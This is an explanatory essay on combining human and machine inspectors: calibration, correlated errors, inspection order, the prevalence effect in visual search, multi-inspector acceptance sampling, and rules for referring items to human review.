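Amin and colleagues measure the redundancy with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Suppose a human and a machine each average four equally informative clues and have two of them in common, for an overlap of 0.5. Treating their judgements as independent counts eight clues' worth of evidence. There are only six distinct clues, and by the paper's formula the two averages together are worth about 5.3, because nobody can separate the shared clues from the rest after the averaging.

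The paper also argues that the overlap is roughly fixed for a given kind of task. If a machine improves by drawing more clues at random from the same pool, the share of its clues that the human also has stays about the same. Real machines don't sample clues at random, but this simplified model suggests that a more accurate machine won't necessarily be more independent of the human.

### When the weaker inspector should prevail

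In the symmetric case, a human who was right 80% of the time could never change the verdict of a machine that was right 90% of the time. Suppose now that the machine's 90% is an average. It is right on 98% of three quarters of the items and on 66% of the rest, and it reports which group each item belongs to:

0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 66% = 90%

Let the human be right on 80% of both groups. On the easier three quarters, the machine's odds of being right are 49 to 1 and the human's are 4 to 1, so the manager should follow the machine. On the harder quarter, the machine's odds are only about 1.9 to 1, so the human's verdict should prevail. The accuracy of the pair is then

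0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 80% = 93.5%

Out of 1,000 items, errors fall from 100 to 65 because a different inspector is better in each group. The two-party theorem still holds within each group. The calculation doesn't require independent errors, since the manager follows only one party's judgement on each item.

Deferring to the more reliable party does require some calibration, meaning that the machine's stated confidence must match how often it is right. Small discrepancies are harmless. If the machine's stated confidence on the harder quarter were 72%, the manager would still follow the human there. If it were 90%, the machine's apparent odds of 9 to 1 would exceed the human's, so the manager would follow the machine on every item and accuracy would fall back to 90%. Underconfidence can be worse. If the machine's stated confidence were only 75% on the items it gets 98% right, the manager would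 follow the human on every item, and accuracy would be 80%.

The machine's confidence has to distinguish likely errors from likely successes as well as be right on average. A machine that is right 90% of the time and assigned 90% confidence to every item would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence wouldn't help the manager find the harder quarter of the items.

The human also has to be good at the items that are difficult for the machine. The pair gains a quarter of the difference between the human's accuracy on those items and the machine's 66%. If the human is right on 60% of them and about 87% of the others, the human's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the manager should follow the machine on every item. As with the hairline cracks, items that are difficult for the machine may well be difficult for the human too.

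### Combining a person's label with a machine's probability

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, turned this idea into a practical method for image classification. The human gives only a label, such as "dog", while the machine gives a probability for every possible label. The method has three steps:

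1. Estimate the human's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label.
2. Calibrate the machine's probabilities. The paper mainly uses temperature scaling, which makes all of them more or less extreme by adjusting a single number, without changing the machine's favourite label.
3. For each possible label, multiply the machine's calibrated probability by the probability that the human would give the observed answer if that label were true. Then rescale the products to add up to 1.

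In one of the paper's examples, a person mistakes a distorted picture of a bear for a dog. The machine gives "bear" a probability of 0.86, which calibration reduces to 0.78. Including the human's answer lowers it to 0.74, so the combined answer is still "bear".

With two labels, the method multiplies the machine's odds by the human's likelihood ratio. Suppose the machine reports a calibrated probability of a defect for each item, the cost ratio is 5, and the human's likelihood ratios are 8 and 0.22. The human's verdict then changes the decision whenever the machine's probability is between about 2.4% and 47%. With verdicts alone, the human should have had no influence at this cost ratio.

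Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images that people had labelled online: CIFAR-10H, with 10,000 small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet-16H, with distorted photographs in sixteen. The error rates for one machine on each were:

| Images | Human | Machine | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

When the researchers used only the machine's labels, without its probabilities, the combination failed to beat the better party on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H it succeeded for one type of classifier, but only with many labelled examples. The full method needed as few as ten. It needs so few because it starts by assuming that the human is equally accurate on every category, then uses the examples to adjust that assumption.

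The researchers also made a machine more or less confident without changing any of its labels. When the machine was very overconfident, the combination's error rate approached the machine's own, and when it was very underconfident, the error rate approached the human's. The manager in the symmetric example would see the same pattern.

The method still assumes conditional independence. Kerrigan and colleagues found the dependence in their two datasets to be fairly weak, but Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show how this assumption can fail. A machine might extract all the information in an image and correctly report an 80% chance of a defect. If a human with a likelihood ratio of 8 flags the same image, the rule raises the probability to 97%, although the human has seen nothing that the machine hadn't already taken into account.

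Nalisnick and colleagues therefore expected better calibration to help reliably only when the human has separate information. On ImageNet-16H, where both parties see the same picture, the best-calibrated version of the machine never gave the best combination. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compared calibrated machines with extremely over- and underconfident ones. The researchers then used images of skin lesions and a simulated human who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Here the best-calibrated version gave the best combination. A real doctor would normally look at the lesion too, so the simulation is an extreme case that favours calibration.

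They also cite a result by Peng and co-authors that, apart from trivial cases, no fixed rule for combining several calibrated predictors can guarantee never to do worse than the worst of them. Good calibration therefore can't replace a record of how the two parties' judgements vary together.

### Correlation and the accuracy gap

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built the correlation into their model. The human and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label of an image, and the correct label tends to score higher than the others. Their scores for the same label are correlated. The machine's scores can be read directly from its confidence, but the human's must be inferred from the label they choose and a rating of low, medium or high confidence. The model learns the correlation and each party's ability from images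 with known labels, then calculates the most probable label for new ones.

The data came from five older image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG-19, and from 145 people, who made 28,997 classifications of 4,800 distorted images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A machine's judgements are therefore more independent of a human's than of another machine's.

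Complementarity usually means that human and machine together do better than the better of the two alone. Steyvers and colleagues set a different standard, under which the mixed pair must beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Let *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>M</sub> be the strengths of the human and the machine, meaning how far the correct label's score stands out from the rest, and let ρ be the correlation within a pair. If both parties' scores are equally spread out, the strengths of the pairs are:

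- two humans: *a*<sub>H</sub> × √[2 / (1 + ρ<sub>HH</sub>)]
- two machines: *a*<sub>M</sub> × √[2 / (1 + ρ<sub>MM</sub>)]
- one of each: √[(*a*<sub>H</sub>² + *a*<sub>M</sub>² − 2ρ<sub>HM</sub> *a*<sub>H</sub> *a*<sub>M</sub>) / (1 − ρ<sub>HM</sub>²)]

A stronger pair is more accurate, so the mixed pair is the most accurate only if it is the strongest of the three. The paper illustrates this condition with correlations of 0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two machines. With those correlations, a human who is weaker than the machine must have at least 72% of its strength, and a machine that is weaker than the human must have at least 79% of the human's. A lower correlation within the mixed pair allows a larger gap in ability. If its scores were uncorrelated, the minimums would fall to 41% and 48%.

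The usual standard is much easier to meet in this model. The mixed pair's squared strength exceeds the machine's by (*a*<sub>H</sub> − ρ<sub>HM</sub> *a*<sub>M</sub>)² / (1 − ρ<sub>HM</sub>²), which is never negative, so even a much weaker human should add something unless the ratio of the human's strength to the machine's equals the correlation. This assumes that whoever combines the judgements can see both parties' full scores. It also assumes that the model's parameters are known, as *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes of the theoretical analysis.

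In the experiment, combining only the human's and machine's labels gave an accuracy of 63.6% on the most distorted images. Adding both parties' confidence and a record of which categories each tends to confuse raised it to 74.8%. Leaving out the machine's confidence reduced this to 70.1%, and leaving out the human's reduced it to 73.8%. The machine's confidence matters more, probably in part because it covers all sixteen labels while the person gives one rating. Still, asking people how sure they are takes little effort.

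### Tests with newer models

The first results with language models were encouraging. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models to tell real research abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved every team of one or more models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped. They had deliberately avoided the best models available, reasoning that a vastly superior model may leave a human nothing to add.

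Choosing between human and machine answers by confidence has helped less with newer models and more varied tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on 1,586 questions, including long reading passages, factual research and the detection of deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the human raters 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by calibrated confidence gave 69.3%, only 0.4 points better than the model alone. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

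A gap of 19 points in accuracy might explain that result on its own, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found much the same problem with closely matched parties. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as AI agents' plans that might be unsafe and statements that might be lies, and compared them with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for a human committee and a model, against 0.60 for the two models. (These are correlations between right and wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the correlations between hidden scores in Steyvers and colleagues' model.)

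The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Somebody who always knew which of them to believe would be right 78.0% of the time. Real methods fell far short of that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, calibration methods and human–model pairings. For each combination, they picked the method of choosing between answers that did best on the test data. The result was still on average 0.3 points worse than using the better party alone, although picking methods this way should, if anything, have made them look better than they were.

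The researchers chose tasks on which the models did poorly, so the 12.7% is probably higher than it would be on ordinary work. That makes the failure to exploit it more striking, and the most likely explanation is that the confidence signals are weak. When a correct answer and a wrong one are picked at random, Sonnet is more confident in the correct one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement within the human committee is higher for the correct answer 64% of the time. Recalibration brought the stated probabilities closer to the true success rates overall, but didn't necessarily make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

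## Who inspects first, and what the second inspector sees

In the examples so far, both inspectors examine all 1,000 items. The manager can save labour by having one inspector examine them all first and the other re-examine only some of them.

Suppose the machine goes first. It flags 135 items and passes 865. If the human re-examines the flagged items and may clear them, the line scraps an item only when both inspectors flag it, which is the both-must-flag rule. If the human re-examines the passed items and may pull them out, one flag is enough, which is the either-may-flag rule. With fixed error rates and independent verdicts, the results are the same as when both inspectors looked at everything:

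| The human re-examines | Human looks | Resulting rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged items | 135 | both must flag | 28 | 4.5 |
| passed items | 865 | either may flag | 2 | 130.5 |
| everything | 1,000 | whichever the manager chooses | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |

Having the human inspect every item doesn't improve the decisions, because every rule that can be optimal on this line accepts the machine's verdict on at least one of its two piles. Inspecting every item does produce a full record of both verdicts, which the manager needs to count the mistakes that both the human and the machine make.

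Re-examining items is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. At a cost ratio of 1, re-examining the 135 flagged items saves 22.5 units, so each look must cost less than about a sixth as much as a false alarm. At a cost ratio of 20, re-examining the 865 passed items saves 74.5 units, so the limit is about a twelfth.

### Which inspector should go first

If the human goes first, the machine re-examines either 170 flagged items or 830 passed ones. The same number of items is scrapped, because the probability that both inspectors flag an item doesn't depend on who looks first. *Optimal sequencing of inspection of dependent characteristics* (1999) similarly proves that when several characteristics of one product are checked, the joint probabilities of the observed results are the same in any order, even if the inspections are error-prone and the characteristics depend on each other.

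The order does change the labour. Let *k*<sub>M</sub> and *k*<sub>H</sub> be the costs of one look by the machine and the human, and let *s*<sub>M</sub> and *s*<sub>H</sub> be the shares of all items they flag (0.135 and 0.170). Under the both-must-flag rule, the cost per item is

- machine first: *k*<sub>M</sub> + *s*<sub>M</sub> × *k*<sub>H</sub>
- human first: *k*<sub>H</sub> + *s*<sub>H</sub> × *k*<sub>M</sub>

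The machine should therefore go first if *k*<sub>M</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>M</sub>) is less than *k*<sub>H</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>H</sub>). Under the both-must-flag rule, an item that the first inspector passes needs no second look, so the inspector with the lower cost per item passed should start. Under the either-may-flag rule, an item that the first inspector flags needs no second look, so the manager should compare *k*/*s* instead. On this line, the machine should start if its look costs less than 1.04 times the human's under the both-must-flag rule, or less than 0.79 times under the either-may-flag rule. Machine looks usually cost far less than either threshold.

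Longer sequences need more searching. In 1983, Raz and Thomas proposed using branch and bound to find the cheapest sequence of fallible inspectors. This method builds sequences step by step and abandons any that can no longer cost less than the best one found. Raz and Bricker (1993) applied it to several types of sequence, and *Optimal sequence of partial inspections subject to errors* (1994) changed the 1983 cost model slightly so that a formula could replace the search.

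*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* models production lines with several stages. In this model, known and constant error rates sometimes changed how many inspection stations a line should have and where they should go, but random variation in an inspector's performance hardly mattered. An inspector's error rates can also change systematically with the pile of items being inspected, which is a more serious problem for inspection in series.

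### People miss more when defects are rare

The machine sorts the items into two piles for the human. Defects make up 67% of the flagged items but only 1.2% of the passed ones, compared with 10% on the whole line. Researchers in industrial inspection call the fall in detection at successive stages of reinspection the fault-rate effect, and psychologists call the same tendency the prevalence effect.

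Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, replied that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key because they responded too quickly after a long run of "no" answers. When they could correct their last response, they caught many of their mistakes. If this explained all the misses, a manager could fix the problem by letting inspectors correct their last response.

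Later evidence makes that unlikely. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also raised false alarms.

The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Prevalence stayed at about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each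 of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the pooled rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been less able to spot cancer in the clinic as well as more reluctant to report it.

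A loss of attention could explain such a drop. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). That explanation is hard to reconcile with the pooled evidence from Caruso and colleagues, who found a large change in criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity.

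Rarity may matter separately for each kind of defect. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the ten defects in the passed pile were of ten different kinds, each kind would make up only about 0.12% of the pile.

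The human may also struggle because the machine has already removed the easy defects. *Errors in visual search* finds that misses of clearly visible targets are almost random, so another look has a good chance of catching them. People miss faint targets more consistently. In the earlier example with hairline cracks, the human would miss six of the ten defects in the passed pile even without a prevalence effect.

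### When the shift goes the other way

The prevalence effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted almost one standard deviation further in studies where people learned after every image whether they were right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. There the shift reversed, and people put more borderline cases into a category as it became rarer. In some more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the usual shift without reversing it.

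Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found a reversed pattern in a task much like re-examining a pile chosen by a machine. They showed 226 people 150 galaxy images each, drawn from those that a classifier had referred to humans, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth, without giving feedback. Participants were right about 62% of the smooth galaxies when these made up 90% of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 79% when they made up 10%. They were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority.

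Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a rough balance between the two answers and grew suspicious of long runs of the same one. In the lopsided sets, the longer people had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were newcomers whom nobody had warned about the imbalance. By contrast, an inspector who has spent a month on the passed pile presumably knows that nearly all of it is sound.

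A factory inspector rarely learns whether a verdict was right, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback probably overstate the effect on a production line. But the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study knew from long experience that cancer is rare. Either way, the manager should measure the human's error rates separately on each pile.

### What the shift costs

When defects are rare, it makes sense to require more evidence before flagging an item, so more misses don't necessarily mean worse decisions. The following table compares three criteria for a human who re-examines the 865 passed items, with d′ at about 2.1 in each case. Costs are totals for the whole line, including the machine's false alarms.

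| Human on the passed pile | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost at *r* = 5 | Cost at *r* = 20 | Cost at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | – | – | 95 | 245 | 545 |
| Criterion unchanged | 0.80 | 0.10 | 140.5 | 170.5 | **230.5** |
| More cautious | 0.60 | 0.03 | **91** | **151** | 271 |
| Less cautious | 0.90 | 0.20 | 221 | 236 | 266 |

At a cost ratio of 20, the more cautious human misses two more defects but raises 60 fewer false alarms, which lowers the total cost. Even at a cost ratio of 5, where the manager was right to ignore the original human, using the cautious one's judgements lowers the total cost slightly. The caution raises the total cost only when a miss costs more than about 30 times as much as a false alarm. A missed cancer or bomb is surely worse than that, which is why the prevalence effect causes most concern in hospitals and airports.

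A shift in the other direction, as in Pesenti and colleagues' experiment, would worsen results at lower cost ratios. At a cost ratio of 20, adding the less cautious human saves only nine units compared with the machine alone and requires 865 looks.

Most items in the flagged pile are defective, so a human who adjusts to the prevalence becomes more willing to flag. If the human's hit rate there is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, the rule that both must flag an item produces 19 misses and 9 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 1, this reduces the total cost from 32.5 to 28.

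### Keeping the human's criterion steady

The order of inspection does matter when misses are very costly. A conventional classifier with a fixed threshold applies the same standard to every pile, so the manager could have the human inspect first, at the line's natural prevalence of 10%, and the machine re-examine what the human passes. Under the either-may-flag rule, this takes 1,000 human looks instead of 865. If it prevents the cautious shift at a cost ratio of 50, it saves about 40 units for 135 extra looks. Under the both-must-flag rule, putting the human first would require 865 extra looks.

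Some machines respond to prevalence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AI-drafted financial briefs that each contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. According to the instructions, looking up a figure took 3 minutes and an undetected error wasted 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error (27 minutes out of 600). The reviewer checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common, though not in the way the paper's model predicted.

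The manager could also plant known defects in the passed pile. Bringing the pile back to 10% prevalence would take about 85 of them and add about a tenth to the human's work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a similar remedy for visual search. But planted targets may be a poor substitute for another reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

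### What the factory studies found

Industrial engineers began modelling these problems well before the psychologists' experiments. In *The Two-Inspector Problem*, Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker (1986) modelled inspectors as cautious signal detectors and compared ways of combining two of them. For each inspector, a program chose the best payoff matrix, the set of rewards and penalties that determines how much evidence the inspector demands. Two inspectors performed better than one, but the method of combining them changed performance by only 5% to 10%.

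This seems to contradict the earlier results for the line, where the both-must-flag rule cost more than three times as much as the either-may-flag rule at a cost ratio of 20. The difference is that the inspectors on the line had fixed criteria. If the manager could set both criteria freely, the bell-curve model gives these results at the same cost ratio:

| Rule | Cost with original criteria | Cost with best criteria | Human's best hit rate | Human's best false-alarm rate |
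|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 564.5 | 156 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Either may flag | 170.5 | 147 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The gap shrinks to about 6%, in line with the 1986 result. The choice of rule therefore matters much less if each inspector's criterion suits the rule. But under the both-must-flag rule, the human must then flag more than half of the sound items, and it may be hard to persuade anyone to work that way. Under the either-may-flag rule, the human must have almost exactly the same rates as the cautious inspector in the previous table.

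Early comparisons of people and machines are mostly of historical interest. Drury and Sinclair (1983), in *Human and machine performance in an inspection task*, had inspectors and a prototype device examine the same 162 metal cylinders. For each of four types of fault, they plotted the device's hit rate against its false-alarm rate over a range of thresholds and compared each inspector with that curve. The inspectors did significantly better. The device could locate most faults but was less consistent in judging which were serious enough to reject.

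One response to that weakness was to divide the work within each item, with a machine searching and a person deciding. *Evaluation of best system performance* (Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2003) compared this arrangement with a human working alone and with a system in which human and computer shared both the searching and the deciding. The shared system performed best. The computer's most accurate setting was one the paper calls "risky", which presumably means quick to flag. This would make sense if the human could clear its false alarms. In the bell-curve model of the line, the best machine for the both-must-flag rule also flags more readily than before, with a false-alarm rate of about 16% instead of 5%.

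*Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (Sylla, 1993) applied the model of the cautious signal detector to combinations of people and machine vision. Sylla followed it with an experiment, reported in *Experimental investigation of human and machine-vision arrangements in inspection tasks* (2002). The machines in all these studies are decades old, so their scores don't show how a current machine would compare with a person, but the arithmetic for the different arrangements of person and machine is less dated.

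### Several inspectors and a whole lot

Sometimes the manager must accept or reject a whole production lot based on a sample. In the simplest scheme, known as acceptance sampling, the lot passes if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The standard calculations assume one inspector who never errs. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, derive the chance of accepting a lot when several fallible inspectors examine the same sample.

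If an item counts as sound only when every inspector passes it, the group's miss rate is the product of the individual miss rates. The group's false-alarm rate is one minus the probability that everyone correctly passes a sound item. For three humans with the rates of the one on the line, this gives

miss rate = 0.20³ = 0.8%

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.90³ = 27.1%

Under a majority rule, the miss rate is 10.4% and the false-alarm rate is 2.8%. Suppose the three humans inspect 20 items from a defect-free lot, and the lot passes if they reject at most two. It passes about 98% of the time under the majority rule, 68% with a single human, and only 6% if all three must pass each item. Maisano and colleagues likewise find that the majority rule still works well at moderate to high error rates, while requiring unanimity is too strict unless errors are very rare.

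A majority vote helps only if each inspector is right more often than not, which may not be true when defects are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling more people's judgements reduced errors in almost every condition. One exception was the miss rate in a condition with 10% prevalence, where individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three independent inspectors each miss 55% of defects, a majority vote among them misses 57.5%.

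The order in which the manager combines the verdicts can determine whether a lot passes. Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo (2025), in *Acceptance sampling with multiple inspectors*, study a small Italian maker of luxury garments where typically three to five people inspect the same pieces without knowing each other's verdicts. Suppose three inspectors examine six garments, and the lot passes if no more than one is defective. Each inspector flags two garments, and no two inspectors flag the same one. If each inspector judges the lot separately, all three reject it. But if the majority decides on each garment first, all six count as sound and the lot passes.

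Franceschini and colleagues recommend measuring how well the inspectors agree, and investigating further when agreement is poor. They also defend keeping the inspectors blind to each other's verdicts. They cite the statistician W. Edwards Deming's warning that two successive full inspections can be less reliable than one, because each inspector relies on the other to do the job.

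## Deciding which items a person should review

So far the manager has sent the human whole piles of items. Within a pile, though, the machine may be almost certain to be right about some items and do little better than guessing on others. To choose item by item, the manager has to work out what a human verdict on each one is worth.

The value of a second verdict is how much it lowers the expected cost. From the earlier totals for whole piles, this is about 0.17 units per flagged item at a cost ratio of 1 and about 0.09 units per passed item at a cost ratio of 20. Reviewing the other pile saves nothing in either case, because the human's verdict can't change the decision there. For the same reason, reviewing either pile saves nothing at a cost ratio of 5.

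### What one look is worth

The manager can be more selective if the machine gives a calibrated probability that each item is defective. Let *p* be that probability, *h* the human's hit rate, *f* the human's false-alarm rate and *r* the cost ratio. In units of one false alarm, passing the item costs *rp* on average and rejecting it costs 1 − *p*. Without the human, the manager takes the cheaper option. Following the human's verdict costs *rp*(1 − *h*) in misses and (1 − *p*)*f* in false alarms, so

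saving from a look = min(*rp*, 1 − *p*) − [*rp*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If this value is negative, the manager should ignore the human's verdict, so the review has no value. If it is positive, the manager should follow the verdict, because when a yes-or-no verdict can change the decision, the best decision always matches it. Deferring to the human on such an item is therefore as good as combining the two judgements, unless the human also reports a level of confidence.

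The saving is largest when passing and rejecting would cost the same, which happens at *p* = 1/(1 + *r*). At a cost ratio of 5, that is a probability of 17%, and a look by the line's human then saves 0.58 units. If a look costs *k*, it is worth having when *p* lies between

(*f* + *k*)/(*rh* + *f*)  and  (1 − *f* − *k*)/(1 − *f* + *r*(1 − *h*))

The manager passes items whose probability of being defective is below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one and refers the rest to the human. With a cost ratio of 5 and looks that cost a tenth as much as a false alarm, the thresholds are 4.9% and 42%. The manager therefore rejects an item with an even chance of being defective without referring it. A pass from the human would lower the odds of a defect only to 2 to 9, and rejecting is better than passing whenever the odds are above 1 to 5.

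The next table applies the rule to the line at a cost ratio of 5. It uses the bell-curve model of the machine, with d′ at about 2.9, to calculate how the probabilities would be spread over the 1,000 items. The costs shown exclude the cost of looking at the items.

| Items referred | Probabilities referred | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 43 | 95 |
| 52 | 9.8% to 32% | 9 | 27 | 72 |
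| 104 | 4.9% to 42% | 7 | 25 | 62 |
| 160 | 2.4% to 47% | 6 | 27 | 60 |

The first 52 reviews save 23 units, the next 52 save 10 and the 56 after that save about 2. Reviewing the other 840 items would save nothing. When the manager had only the machine's verdicts, human review could not lower the cost at this cost ratio, yet about a hundred well-chosen reviews cut the cost by a third. If the manager instead picked 104 items at random and followed the human's judgement on those, the cost would rise to about 105.

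Referring items this way also eases the problem of having a person search for rare defects. About 16% of the 104 referred items are defective, compared with 1.2% of those the machine passes.

The calculation assumes that the human is as accurate on the referred items as on the rest. This probably overstates the human's accuracy, since an item with a middling score may be ambiguous to anyone. If the human's hit rate on these items were 0.60 instead of 0.80, the most a review could save would drop from 0.58 to 0.42 units.

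### Choosing the two thresholds

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies the same kind of rule for a manager with a fixed number of reviews. It assumes that the machine's probabilities are calibrated and that reviewers never err. If both kinds of error are also equally bad, the benefit of reviewing an item with probability *p* simplifies to min(*p*, 1 − *p*), and the manager should refer the items with probabilities nearest to one half until no reviews are left.

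That advice depends heavily on the costs being equal. On the line, at a cost ratio of 5, review is most valuable for items with about a 17% chance of being defective, so those closest to 50% are a poor choice.

To test how much a limited number of reviews helps, Muric and Minton simulated sets of 10,000 items, with most scores near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. They tried 900 pairs of thresholds and ran each pair 100 times. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are right and equals 1 when there are no errors. With equal numbers of high and low scores, the best F1 score from reviewing 20% of the items was about 0.93. Further reviews helped less and less, much as on the line.

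They also found that a system with mostly low scores needed far more review than one with mostly high scores, and attributed the difference to less confident predictions. But the two simulated distributions are mirror images, so the predictions are equally confident in both. The more likely explanation is that F1 does not count sound items that are correctly passed. An inspection manager has reason to be wary of F1, since most items on a typical line are sound and scrapping them costs money.

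Muric and Minton then applied the method to their own software for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They estimated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs sent to a reviewer. They had no record of the right answers, so they calculated the score by assuming that the software's probabilities were correct. An overconfident classifier would appear to do just as well, so the result shows only that the procedure runs on real classifier scores, as they acknowledge.

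### Predicting who will be wrong

The manager can use a machine's probability to judge how likely the machine is to be wrong, but also needs to know how likely the human is to be wrong on the same item. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) estimated both for photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. For each photograph they subtracted the algorithm's predicted error from the doctors' predicted error, and gave the algorithm the photographs where this difference was largest.

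Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so its mistakes were all in the rest.

Some of the improvement came from extra opinions by doctors. Raghu and colleagues held the total amount of doctors' work constant, so each photograph the algorithm took over freed a doctor to give a second opinion on another. If doctors have time for one look per photograph and the algorithm handles half the photographs, each remaining photograph can get two looks. The 3.5% therefore partly reflects the accuracy of several doctors together, and a manager who used the algorithm to reduce the number of doctors shouldn't expect to match it.

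The same division of work can make sense even for a manager who considers an algorithm's mistakes much worse than a person's. If the manager can reliably identify the photographs on which the algorithm never errs, the algorithm can judge those no matter how heavily its errors count.

### Training the classifier and the referral rule together

Raghu and colleagues trained their algorithm first and decided afterwards which photographs to give it. This can waste the algorithm's abilities. Suppose a line carries 600 metal castings and 400 circuit boards, and the human never errs on the boards. The manager can choose between two classifiers:

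| | Errors on 600 castings | Errors on 400 boards | Errors alone | Errors if the human takes the boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Castings specialist | 6 | 120 | 126 | 6 |

Training the classifier to make the fewest errors on its own would produce the general one. When a person inspects the boards, the general classifier makes five times as many errors as the specialist, because it used some of its limited capacity to learn about boards it will never judge.

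Learning to defer is the name for methods that train the classifier and the referral rule to suit each other. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, write the quantity to minimise as

team error = P(the machine keeps the item and is wrong) + P(the item goes to the human and the human is wrong)

The designer can penalize each referral or limit the share of items referred. The training data must include both the correct verdict and a human's verdict for every item, so the data are expensive to collect.

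This error is hard to minimise directly. Moving a decision boundary slightly usually changes no verdicts, and when a verdict does change, the error jumps, so a training algorithm has no slope to follow. Designers therefore replace the error with a smooth approximation, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial problem in which a simple classifier and a simple referral rule could together make no errors. All the earlier methods they tried failed to find a good pair, including several that trained the two parts jointly, so joint training is not enough without a suitable surrogate.

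They also proved that the problem itself is hard. Even if the classifier and the referral rule can each divide the items with a single straight boundary and together make no errors, finding a pair of boundaries that does even slightly better than a coin toss can take impractically long in the worst case. This holds unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. Without referral, standard methods quickly find a straight boundary that separates the items perfectly, if there is one.

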